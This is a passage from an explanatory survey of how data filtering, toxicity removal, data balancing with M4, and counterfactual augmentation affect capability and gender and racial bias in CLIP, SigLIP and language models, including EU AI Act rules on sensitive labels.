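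The team trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, either chosen by the filter or drawn at random from the same corpus. Filtering improved the average result on eight standard tests by 1 to 5 per cent in relative terms, so a score of 50 would become 50.5 to 52.5. The largest gains, 10 to 14 per cent, came on a test of school science questions. FineWeb-Edu's own classifier improved results on that test by 11 per cent but changed those on the other seven by about 1 per cent or less, mostly for the worse. The quality scores for the two methods came from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods themselves.

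One of the corpora, FineWeb, has 4.13 trillion tokens. A model trained on 172 billion of them uses about 4 per cent of the corpus with or without a filter. Discarding pages therefore didn't reduce the amount of training data, and the filter only had to choose a better 4 per cent. The results on C4 are harder to interpret because, by the team's count, it has only 173 billion tokens, so picking the best 172 billion would keep nearly all of it.

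### How quickly good data wears out

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied what happens when good data runs short. They trained some CLIP models on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, and others on the tenth of that pool kept by a LAION-style filter. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the models using filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million, the models using the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the models had seen each pair in the filtered set about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the unfiltered pool.

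To predict such reversals, the team began with a standard formula for a model's error after n examples:

error = a · n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, a is a constant, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. When the team ranked the pool by another quality score, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Doubling the number of fresh examples therefore cuts the error above d by 12 per cent for the best tenth and 7 per cent for the fourth-best.

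The team then assumed that usefulness decays with repetition. If a model has already seen an example k times, b becomes

b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is a half-life that depends on the data. Suppose τ is 4. On the fifth viewing k is also 4, so the best tenth's exponent has halved to −0.09, and a fresh pair from the fourth-best tenth is now slightly more useful. This is close to what the team measured, with the best pool falling behind after about four passes.

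CLIP training compares each caption with the images of other pairs, so a repeated pair gets new comparisons in a larger mixture and loses its usefulness more slowly. Under the team's law, mixing p pools of equal size multiplies the half-life of a pair's usefulness by p, so a developer can predict how a mixture will perform from runs on the separate pools. On ImageNet, keeping the top 10 per cent of the pool worked best for training runs of up to about 100 million pairs seen, the top 20 per cent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 per cent for longer runs.

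A filter threshold that suits one training budget can therefore be wrong for another. The exact thresholds may not carry over to larger pools, because Goyal and colleagues estimated them on a pool of a single size. They note that with a pool ten times as large, unfiltered data might only start to outperform filtered data much later.

### Common Crawl with nothing removed

Mohri and colleagues asked whether language models need filters at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, which contains 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples. To find the best result each dataset could produce, they made the models larger and the training longer until the gains levelled off or they ran out of computing power. On the smallest sample, they compared five filters,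 each a stage or part of the DCLM pipeline.

| Filter | Text left |
|---|---|
| Stop words: at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition: no pages with many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: the three filters above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, deduplicated, with only the top-ranked pages | 2.1% |

For the smallest model, unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training. The main measure was loss on three collections that are much tidier than the raw web: English text from C4, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, and machine-written text from Cosmopedia. Models trained on raw pages, most of which the English filter would have thrown out, eventually predicted clean English better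 than models trained on clean English alone. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

The DCLM filter kept only 2.1 per cent of the 670 million tokens. That is 14 million tokens, or about a hundred novels, which a large model soon exhausts. To check whether this shortage explained the result, the team enlarged the DCLM-filtered set to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had left, and the raw pool still performed better.

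The amount of training needed before raw text beats RefinedWeb grows faster than the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a 2-billion-token pool, and ten through a 10-billion-token pool. Total training rose from under 1 billion tokens to about 100 billion, so a pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models reached that point sooner, while a model with 80 million parameters showed no sign of reaching it on the largest pool.

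### Random strings and shuffled words

The team also added two kinds of junk on purpose. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. The other was extra Common Crawl pages with the words on each page shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. In larger models, random strings did less damage and shuffled pages became useful. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The one exception was trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and it was still improving when training stopped. However, shuffled pages made the models worse at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest will be in order.

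Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words belong together. Shuffling a page about France that mentions Paris, for example, leaves both words on the page. The same reasoning applies to stereotypes, though the researchers did not test them. The pointwise mutual information that tracked stereotypes in OLMo and Pythia also does not depend on word order, so a garbled page with "Italy" next to "lazy" could strengthen the link between those words. A filter that removes garbled pages would remove some of these pairings, but no more often than it removes others.

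### The forecast for 240 trillion tokens

The team extrapolated the crossing points to estimate how much compute the whole of DCLM-Pool would need to beat its RefinedWeb version. They did this once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the data, and got about 10³⁰ operations both times.

Mohri and colleagues put the largest known pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, using a figure from 2025, so the forecast would require a run some 2,000 times larger. Even the runs of 10²⁹ operations projected in one forecast by 2030 would be ten times too small. Some runs in 2026 may have exceeded the 2025 figure, but they would have to exceed it by a huge margin to narrow the gap much.

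The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes through the pool. With four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, and it covers only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM-Baseline. I trust the direction of the result more than the number. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important for any model that a developer can train today.

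### Why more data corrects errors but not stereotypes

None of these experiments measured social bias, so they leave open whether whatever stops raw data from hurting a large model would also make the model less biased.

Mohri and colleagues expect the really harmful data to be text that looks reliable but is wrong, such as many pages claiming that Copenhagen is the capital of France. They argue that Common Crawl contains little of it. They searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. Most pages did neither, but supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to one, so more data helps.

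A stereotype is often the majority view as well. In the theoretical part of their paper, the team treats a large model's answer as the share of relevant training examples that give that answer. If this share is P before filtering, afterwards it is

P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × r)

where r is the rate at which the filter keeps the other examples, divided by the rate at which it keeps these. Suppose 90 per cent of the relevant pages name Paris, and a filter is half as likely to keep the wrong pages as the right ones. Then r is 0.5 and the share rises to 95 per cent.

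In the nurse example, women's share P is 0.9. A bigger crawl doesn't change that share, and neither does a filter that keeps captions about male and female nurses at the same rate (r = 1). For an even split, r would have to be 9, meaning the filter keeps captions about male nurses nine times as often as captions about female nurses. A filter for repetition or educational value isn't designed to do that.

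### From 1 billion to 100 billion images

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of image filters came up earlier, also tested the effect of scale. They trained image-text matching models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs from the web, after removing only harmful images and personal information. They trained every model on 100 billion pairs in total, repeating the 1-billion-pair dataset 100 times and the 10-billion-pair dataset 10 times.

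When the models had to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85 per cent of the time. For the largest model, the share was 86.8, 85.0 and 86.6 per cent as the data grew. The models' tendency to match men and women with different jobs, such as manager and secretary, did not shrink between 10 and 100 billion pairs either. This is a better test of scale than the growth of LAION, where the filter threshold changed along with the size, and the result is what we would expect from the nurse example.

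Scale did improve performance on pictures from around the world and in rare languages. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries. A mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying where these pictures came from rose from 35.9 per cent with 10 billion image-text pairs to 41.7 per cent with 100 billion. Gains on cultural tests like this one were statistically significant, while those on standard tests, which mostly use Western pictures, were not. Performance also improved more for rare languages than for common ones. For Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04 per cent of the data, the largest model's error rate in finding a picture from its caption fell from 84 to 80 per cent.

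Changing the mix of languages sometimes did more than adding data. The team raised the shares of seven rare languages to 1 per cent each. For Filipino, this cut the mid-sized model's error in matching pictures to captions from 73 to 63 per cent on the 10-billion-pair dataset. Using ten times more data without the change cut it only to 71 per cent. For Hebrew, the larger dataset helped more.

### English-only data and the rest of the world

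A developer can also lose coverage by keeping only English captions, which is common practice for CLIP-style models. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *No Filter* by training models on English image-caption pairs alone, pairs in all languages, and the same multilingual pairs with captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each dataset, with the same amount of training for each model. The table compares the English-only models with those trained on translated captions.

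| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. On Dollar Street, its accuracy was 29.9 per cent on pictures from homes with monthly incomes below $200 and 62.4 per cent on pictures from the richest group. Training on worldwide data narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. The English data gives better results on ImageNet and COCO, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would choose it and miss these problems.

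Changing the order of training can recover most of the accuracy the developer gives up. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on worldwide data for the first five sixths of the run and on English data for the rest, it scored 70.3 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only models, and 45.9 per cent on landmarks, two points better than those models. Starting with English and finishing with worldwide data gave good landmark scores but lowered the ImageNet score by two points or more. The benefits of worldwide data remained after the team removed the 60 per cent of pairs whose captions matched their images worst, so noise does not explain them.

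Pouget and colleagues distinguish this kind of diversity from stereotyping. A model can correctly recognise a stove in Malawi and still associate stoves with women.

In a filter comparison by Wang and colleagues, the CLIP filter that hurt models on cultural tests also reduced their preference for "male". In the final models, the preference was 81 per cent with unfiltered English data, 64 per cent with the CLIP filter and 86 per cent with another quality filter. The figure for the CLIP-filtered models varied between 61 and 77 per cent during training, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though they were always less skewed than the unfiltered ones. The reduction would have been hard to predict from the filtered data, since a similar CLIP filter lowered the share of women's faces in DataComp. Researchers therefore have to train a model on filtered data to find out how the filter affects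 its bias.

### What removing toxic text costs

Filtering out toxic language also involves a trade-off. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text, then finetuned and tested them. The table shows how some of the filters changed average question-answering performance compared with a model trained on all of C4 (the version without its blocklist).

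| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, stronger | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, mild | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity, stronger | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Reversed: the least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that toxicity filters may hurt results simply because they leave less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger quality filter removed slightly more text than the stronger toxicity filter and still improved results. The toxic pages contained something useful for answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

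Books in the Pile, another large corpus, scored high on the quality classifier but also had the most profane and sexual language. Leaving them out reduced toxic output and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 per cent. This overlap may help explain why quality filters made the models produce more toxic text, but a reversed quality filter had the same effect, so the classifier's score doesn't capture every relevant feature of the text. Neither filter alone can give a developer both clean output and good answers.

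### Adding 4chan to the training data

Another option is to leave toxic text in the training data and correct the model later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, then repeated the training with added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive discussion, making up 5 to 25 per cent of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and ran each mixture twice.

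They then tried several corrections. The most effective was steering, which works as follows:

1. Train simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words.
2. Choose the 30 heads where this works best.
3. While the model writes, shift the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction. A larger shift means stronger steering.

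The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset that includes hostile statements about 13 groups.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |

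The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison considers both toxicity and loss. Strong steering of the C4 model raised its loss from 2.60 to 2.88 and left a toxicity score of 19.8. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower score, 16.3, with a loss of only 2.65. The near-zero score in the table came with a much higher loss of 3.23.

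Li and colleagues think that a model which rarely sees toxic text stores toxicity in directions shared with unrelated concepts, so steering it away from toxicity damages other abilities. In a toy model with too few dimensions for everything it had to learn, patterns overlapped less with others as they became more common. In the Olmo models, classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 25 per cent of the training data was 4chan text. This gain was small, but it was more visible among the best attention heads, which steering uses.

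The benefit has limits. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 per cent 4chan text and rose beyond that. Supervised finetuning gained less than two points. Anyone who downloads an open model can skip the correction, as they can with output filters, and here that leaves them with the more toxic version.

The study measured toxicity, not stereotypes, and its explanation gives little reason to expect the same benefit for both. According to that explanation, 4chan posts help because toxic language is scarce in C4. But links between jobs and gender are common in ordinary web text, so a model already has plenty of examples to learn from.

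## Balancing the training data of CLIP

Data balancing deliberately changes ratios in a corpus, such as that of female to male nurses, which more web data or stricter quality filters leave roughly the same. In the most direct test of this idea, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models with and without balanced data, nearly all of them on 1 billion image-text pairs each. The pairs came from WebLI, Google's collection of web images and alt-text.

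### How the algorithm chooses examples

The team's algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), sets the chance that each pair stays in the training set. Every pair has a label s, which is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a given group and 0 if not, and a similar label y for each occupation. The developer chooses a target share π for the group. M4 then searches for weights q, between 0 and 1, that meet two kinds of condition:

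|average of q · (s − π)| ≤ ε₁

|average of q · (s − π) · y| ≤ ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. The first condition requires the group's share of the whole dataset to be close to the target, and the second requires the same within each occupation. If women make up half of the people in the dataset and half of the nurses, a woman is as likely as a man to be a nurse, so the association bias is zero.

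Take the invented corpus of 1,000 captions about women, 90 of them nurses, and 1,000 about men, ten of them nurses. With a target of one half, the weights that keep the most data are these:

| | Pairs before | Chance of staying | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 90 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Other women | 910 | 1 | 910 |
| Other men | 990 | 0.92 | 910 |

The balanced set has 920 women and 920 men, with ten nurses in each group. Balancing removed only 8 per cent of the pairs but 80 per cent of the nurses, because it can only discard pairs and so had to remove female nurses to match the smaller number of male nurses.

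The tolerance has to be very small for rare occupations. Before balancing, the average for nurses in the second condition is (45 − 5) ÷ 2,000 = 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.02 would leave the 90:10 split unchanged.

M4 updates its weights after each pair it processes, which makes it practical for billions of pairs. It keeps the weights as close as possible to a common sampling rate, and if the conditions conflict, it allows some violations but penalises them. The team then dropped pairs at random according to the weights and kept 90 per cent, the largest share that could still meet the conditions. M4 adjusts the data towards whatever target the developer sets, whereas OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 was meant to restore the make-up of the unfiltered data.

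The labels come from an image classifier and from a word search of the captions, and M4 treats the two sources separately. Either source can miss something. The caption "archery bow and arrow aim", for example, doesn't mention gender, but the classifier found a woman in the picture. Merging the sources can hide a skew. In the paper's example of eight image-caption pairs, half of each group has a trait if a label from either source counts. In the image labels alone, half of one group has the trait and nobody in the other does, and a model that learns from the images would pick up that skew.

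### Balanced data at the start or the end

To find out when balancing matters, the team trained some models on either the original or the balanced data throughout, and switched others from one to the other after 10 or 90 per cent of training. They ran each set-up with three random seeds.

To measure representation bias, the team had the models label 8,000 ImageNet pictures, mostly of animals or objects, as "man" or "woman". Balancing the data reduced the imbalance between the two labels, while training for longer on the original data did little. The data used last in training had a strong effect even when it made up only 10 per cent of the total, so finetuning on balanced data works well against this bias. For the same reason, someone who downloads a balanced model and finetunes it on ordinary web data could undo much of the improvement.

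To test for association bias, the study had the models compare photographs of men and women with the names of occupations. Longer training on the original data increased the bias, and balancing reduced it. Here, though, the bias changed gradually with the amount of time spent training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer who finetuned briefly on balanced data and then checked only the ImageNet pictures could easily miss the association bias that remained.

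The difference may arise because a general preference for "man" is a single tendency that a small adjustment can shift, while associations consist of many links that a model has to relearn one by one. The team did not test this explanation.

The balanced models could tell men from women in photographs about as well as the others, so their lower bias was not simply due to losing the ability to recognise gender.

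### Forty-two proxies

Even if half the pilots in the data are women, a model may still associate pilots with men, because a cockpit looks like machinery and machinery may appear with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call such intermediate attributes proxies. They had a language model suggest 42 of them, including "briefcase", "tools", "sewing" and "helmet", and made a third version of the data in which gender was also uncorrelated with these proxies.

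Adding proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with large internal representations and long training. This makes sense because the test pictures contain many objects like those on the list. But adding proxies resulted in more association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone.

The team attributes this to the extra conditions competing with the original ones. Suppose most of the ten male nurses in the invented corpus are sitting at computers, and computers appear mostly with men in the rest of the data. To break the link between men and computers, M4 has to discard pictures of men with computers, including some of the male nurses it needs to keep.

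According to the paper, balancing only some proxies can, in theory, strengthen the remaining links between gender and occupation. Nobody can list every object that connects a job with a gender, so a longer list of proxies doesn't guarantee a better result.

### What happens to the models' abilities

Balancing the training data improved the models' average accuracy at classifying images but made them worse at retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption). Both effects were statistically significant.

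Balancing with M4 improved classification but worsened retrieval because M4 discards pictures of people far more often than other pictures. The number of "adult" labels in the data fell by about 25 per cent. Few ImageNet pictures are about people, so a model with more training on other things does better there. About 40 per cent of the pictures in COCO, a retrieval test, have captions that mention people. Classification also improved and retrieval also got worse when the team dropped pictures of people at random, without balancing the data.

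The team also tried keeping the pictures and replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" in their captions with "person" and "people". This had much less effect on the models' abilities, but a model needs some captions with gendered words to learn what those words mean.

The team also tested balancing on SigLIP, a newer variant of CLIP with a different training loss. They first removed pairs whose images and captions matched poorly, then trained on 10 billion pairs, with and without balancing that included proxies. To measure association bias, they showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it pick which was the nurse, the pilot and so on. The table gives the largest gender gap for any occupation in three sets of photographs, followed by three measures of ability.

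| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption in the top five (COCO) | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Right picture in the top five (COCO) | 73.4% | 73.7% |

This time retrieval did not get worse. The experiment changed the data quality, the model and the length of training at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The gains in ability are also small enough that they might not recur with another random seed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that balancing doesn't have to make a model less capable.

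Balancing reduced the gaps by 12 to 28 per cent, but the remaining bias is large. For the occupation with the largest gap, 29.9, the balanced model picked one gender about 65 per cent of the time and the other 35 per cent.

Quality filtering may also add bias. Ghate and colleagues found that datasets built with sophisticated filters designed to improve performance were often associated with stronger social biases. Both SigLIP models in the table used filtered data, so the comparison can't show whether the filter had increased the bias that balancing then reduced.

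Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is "impactful but insufficient". They recommend using balanced data from the start of training and combining it with corrections during and after training. A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the second recommendation. The team trained simple models to predict from census-style records whether people had high incomes. The rates at which the models predicted high incomes for men and women differed by 18.6 percentage points. Balancing the data cut this gap to 9.1 points. Changing the training objective, or adjusting the predictions afterwards, cut it to about 1 point, though these methods also caused more errors.

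### SigLIP 2

Google DeepMind later released SigLIP 2, a family of models whose training data it had filtered with M4 for both kinds of bias (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). The models were trained on 40 billion examples from WebLI, 90 per cent of them from English pages. The table compares SigLIP 2 with the original SigLIP. The income gap is the largest difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs.

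| Parameters in the image network | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

The middle row means that SigLIP matched random pictures with men 85.5 per cent of the time, while SigLIP 2 was within 7.3 points of an even split. The income gap hardly changed, which is unsurprising because M4 balanced people's attributes and not the wealth of their homes.

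SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in several other ways, including extra training objectives and more languages. The added languages probably don't explain its lower representation bias, because a multilingual version of the original SigLIP had a bias of 37.3, compared with 7.2 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. Balancing is the most likely cause, given the size of the drop and the earlier controlled experiments.

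The smallest model in the table improved much less. Size alone doesn't explain this well, since the original SigLIP was about equally biased at all three sizes. But Tschannen and colleagues gave their smallest models an extra final stage of training, in which a larger model helped choose the most useful examples. If that selection favoured pictures or captions of men, the sensitivity to the last data seen could have brought some of the bias back, though the paper doesn't test this.

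Tschannen and colleagues filtered the data to reduce association bias but report no figure for it. Their results therefore confirm that balancing works at scale on the bias that was already easier to fix, but do not show how much it reduced links between gender and occupation.

### From matching images to generating them

CLIP and SigLIP match images with text but don't generate either, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that their study covers only models of this kind. A balanced CLIP text encoder might make Stable Diffusion's pictures less skewed, but the evidence on such transfer is mixed. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of bias in CLIP, cites one paper that found no effect of pretraining bias on later tasks and another that found an effect only when the later training data was scarce or biased. Stable Diffusion's later training data, LAION, is plentiful but biased, so replacing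 the encoder without also balancing LAION's image-caption pairs would probably not be enough.

Whether captions mention gender also matters more for a generator. Suppose a developer balances pictures of mechanics at 50 women and 50 men. At the rates Seshadri and colleagues found, 16 of the women and 35 of the men would have captions without a gender word. Women would therefore appear in only 31 per cent of the pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt "a mechanic".

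M4's separate labels for captions could prevent this. If the developer sets equal targets for captions that mention women and captions that mention men, the data will have as many captions for "female mechanic" as for "male mechanic". If the captions match the pictures, there will also be as many pictures of women as of men among those captioned without a gender word. Training a generator on data balanced this way would be a good test.

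Much of the recent work on image generators involves finetuning or steering an existing model, which costs far less than pretraining a new one. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) reviews methods that rebalance data, finetune models or add a fairness objective. It describes them as effective but often costly, and hard to apply to closed systems because they require access to the training data or the model's parameters.

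The results also depend on the attribute. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares ways to balance Stable Diffusion's output and reports that finetuning did very well on gender and race but struggled with age. The figures are averages over four occupations, too few to show whether finetuning changes the many other jobs and roles a user might request. The CLIP experiments give some reason to doubt that it does, since brief training on balanced data improved associations less than overall shares.

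A finetuned or balanced model also has a single target built into it, but Nizam and Davis similarly criticize methods applied at the time of the request for typically assuming one fixed idea of fair representation.

### 31,654 combinations

A general remedy would have to cover more groups than men and women, and many more roles than occupations. Girrbach and colleagues' labels for LAION-400M distinguish two genders and seven racial or ethnic groups, which makes 14 combinations. With the 2,261 social categories in the same audit, there would be 31,654 pairs of group and category to balance.

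Many of these cells are nearly empty. If a word appears in 100 captions, each with a picture of one person, and the pictures follow the overall shares in LAION-400M, about 28 will show someone who appears white and about seven someone who appears Black, perhaps three of them women. The rarer groups may have one picture or none. If the smallest group has one picture, giving all 14 groups equal shares means keeping only 14 of the 100 pictures. If a group has none, no choice of weights can make the shares equal. The same scarcity left Girrbach and colleagues' transfer results for race inconclusive.

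Balancing gender and race separately would require fewer conditions, but it can leave their combinations badly skewed. For example, a set of 50 white men and 50 Black women is balanced by gender and by race, yet it has no white women or Black men.

The mathematics becomes less reassuring too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the number of examples M4 needs in order to settle on its weights grows at most in proportion to

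(Q · m · c ÷ η)⁴

where m is the number of groups, c the number of categories, Q the largest weight allowed and η the share of the data kept. With a few groups and occupations, this is manageable. With 14 groups and 2,261 categories, it exceeds 10¹⁸, about a hundred million times the 10 billion images in WebLI. M4 might settle much sooner, since this is a worst case, but the proof would no longer offer any practical guarantee.

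### Labelling people by appearance

M4 can't balance groups without labels, and for billions of web pictures the labels have to come from software. Even small error rates skew the balance considerably when one group is rare. Suppose a classifier gets the gender of 3 per cent of people wrong, and a developer uses it to balance pictures of 90 female and ten male nurses. About three of the women are labelled "male", so roughly a fifth of the supposed male nurses are women. A set with equal numbers of each label would be 61 per cent female. With an error rate of 10 per cent, it would be 74 per cent female.

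Labels for race are even less certain, since Girrbach and colleagues' annotators disagreed on them. The categories are also inconsistent because some refer to race and others to geography or culture. The team acknowledges this but used the categories to match earlier datasets.

Labelling people by appearance also raises ethical objections. The labels may contradict how people identify, and a choice between "male" and "female" leaves out non-binary people. A file that records the apparent ethnicity of millions of people could help someone single them out. Girrbach and colleagues call such labelling "ethically fraught" and will consider sharing their labels only on request, with people who acknowledge the ethical concerns.

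The case for labelling is that without it nobody could have measured or reduced the links between Middle Eastern-looking people and crime-related words in LAION. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest testing their methods on datasets in which people have described themselves, which would give more trustworthy results, although volunteers can't label the whole web.

Some newer methods try to avoid labels. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) connects an existing image generator to a pretrained model that relates images to text, and uses that model to steer the output towards variety and balanced groups. The method works for any attribute without labelled images. However, it relies on how the pretrained model represents each group, which that model may have learned from the same kind of web data. Users of an open model can also leave out the steering, as they can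 with output filters.

### What EU law requires and permits

The EU's AI Act covers the make-up of training data and the use of sensitive labels to correct it. Article 10 requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for each system's intended purpose. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must also look for and take steps to correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. What counts as representative depends on the people the system is meant for, so groups do not necessarily need equal shares of the data.

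High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A general image generator or chatbot does not normally count as high-risk, so Article 10 doesn't require its developer to balance pictures of nurses. A company that builds a hiring tool on top of a general model does have to comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

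Sensitive labels also raise a legal problem. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, so a developer who balanced the data only by gender would face less legal risk than one who also labelled ethnicity.

The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Omnibus extends this permission. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The developer of an image generator can therefore rely on it, but only if all of these conditions hold:

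- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
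- The developer's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The permission applies to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation's own example, a biased tool for deciding permit applications, would readily qualify, but it is less clear that a generator which draws nearly all nurses as women would. The article also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

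Two of the conditions could make balancing harder to check. If a developer can't let other parties see the labels, outside auditors can't use them to verify the result. If the developer has to delete the labels after the correction, it would need to label the data again to find out whether a later version of the model has the same problem.

Privacy advocates think the rules are too loose. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates" safeguards. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's data-protection authorities had also called this use of sensitive data a key concern when they reviewed the proposal in January 2026.

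## Adding data instead of removing it

Balancing a corpus by removing examples leaves a model little to learn from when a group is rare. In the invented corpus with 90 female nurses and ten male ones, removing women until the shares were equal left only 20 nurses. A developer can instead add the missing examples, either by altering existing text or by having a language model write new documents.

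### Swapping the gendered words

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a second copy of the training text with the gender of the people changed. The simplest version works from a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress":

1. Software copies the corpus.
2. In the copy, it replaces every listed word with its partner.
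3. The model trains on the original and the copy together.

One way to balance a corpus is to add a copy of it with the gendered words swapped. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen", which is grammatical and plausible. If 90 sentences about nurses use "she" and ten use "he", the copy has the opposite split, so the combined corpus has 100 of each and no sentences are removed. Nobody has to list the occupations, because the swap affects every word that appears near "he" or "she", including "midwife".

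The method works less well on sentences about particular people. Swapping every listed word in a passage about Elizabeth II would keep her name but change "she" to "he" and "queen" to "king". The method in the 2018 paper therefore leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person.

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) points out that this exception can strengthen a bias. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about executives, of which 60 are about named men, 10 about unnamed men and 30 about unnamed women. The original is 70 per cent male. In the copy, the named men stay men and the unnamed people swap gender, which gives 90 men and 10 women. The combined corpus is 80 per cent male. With less extreme numbers, the exception usually just leaves part of the skew in place.

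Hall Maudslay and colleagues addressed this by swapping names as well. They paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching each name with one about as common and as strongly gendered. They also changed half the documents, chosen at random, instead of duplicating the corpus, because duplication gives nearly every word an even count, which doesn't happen in natural text.

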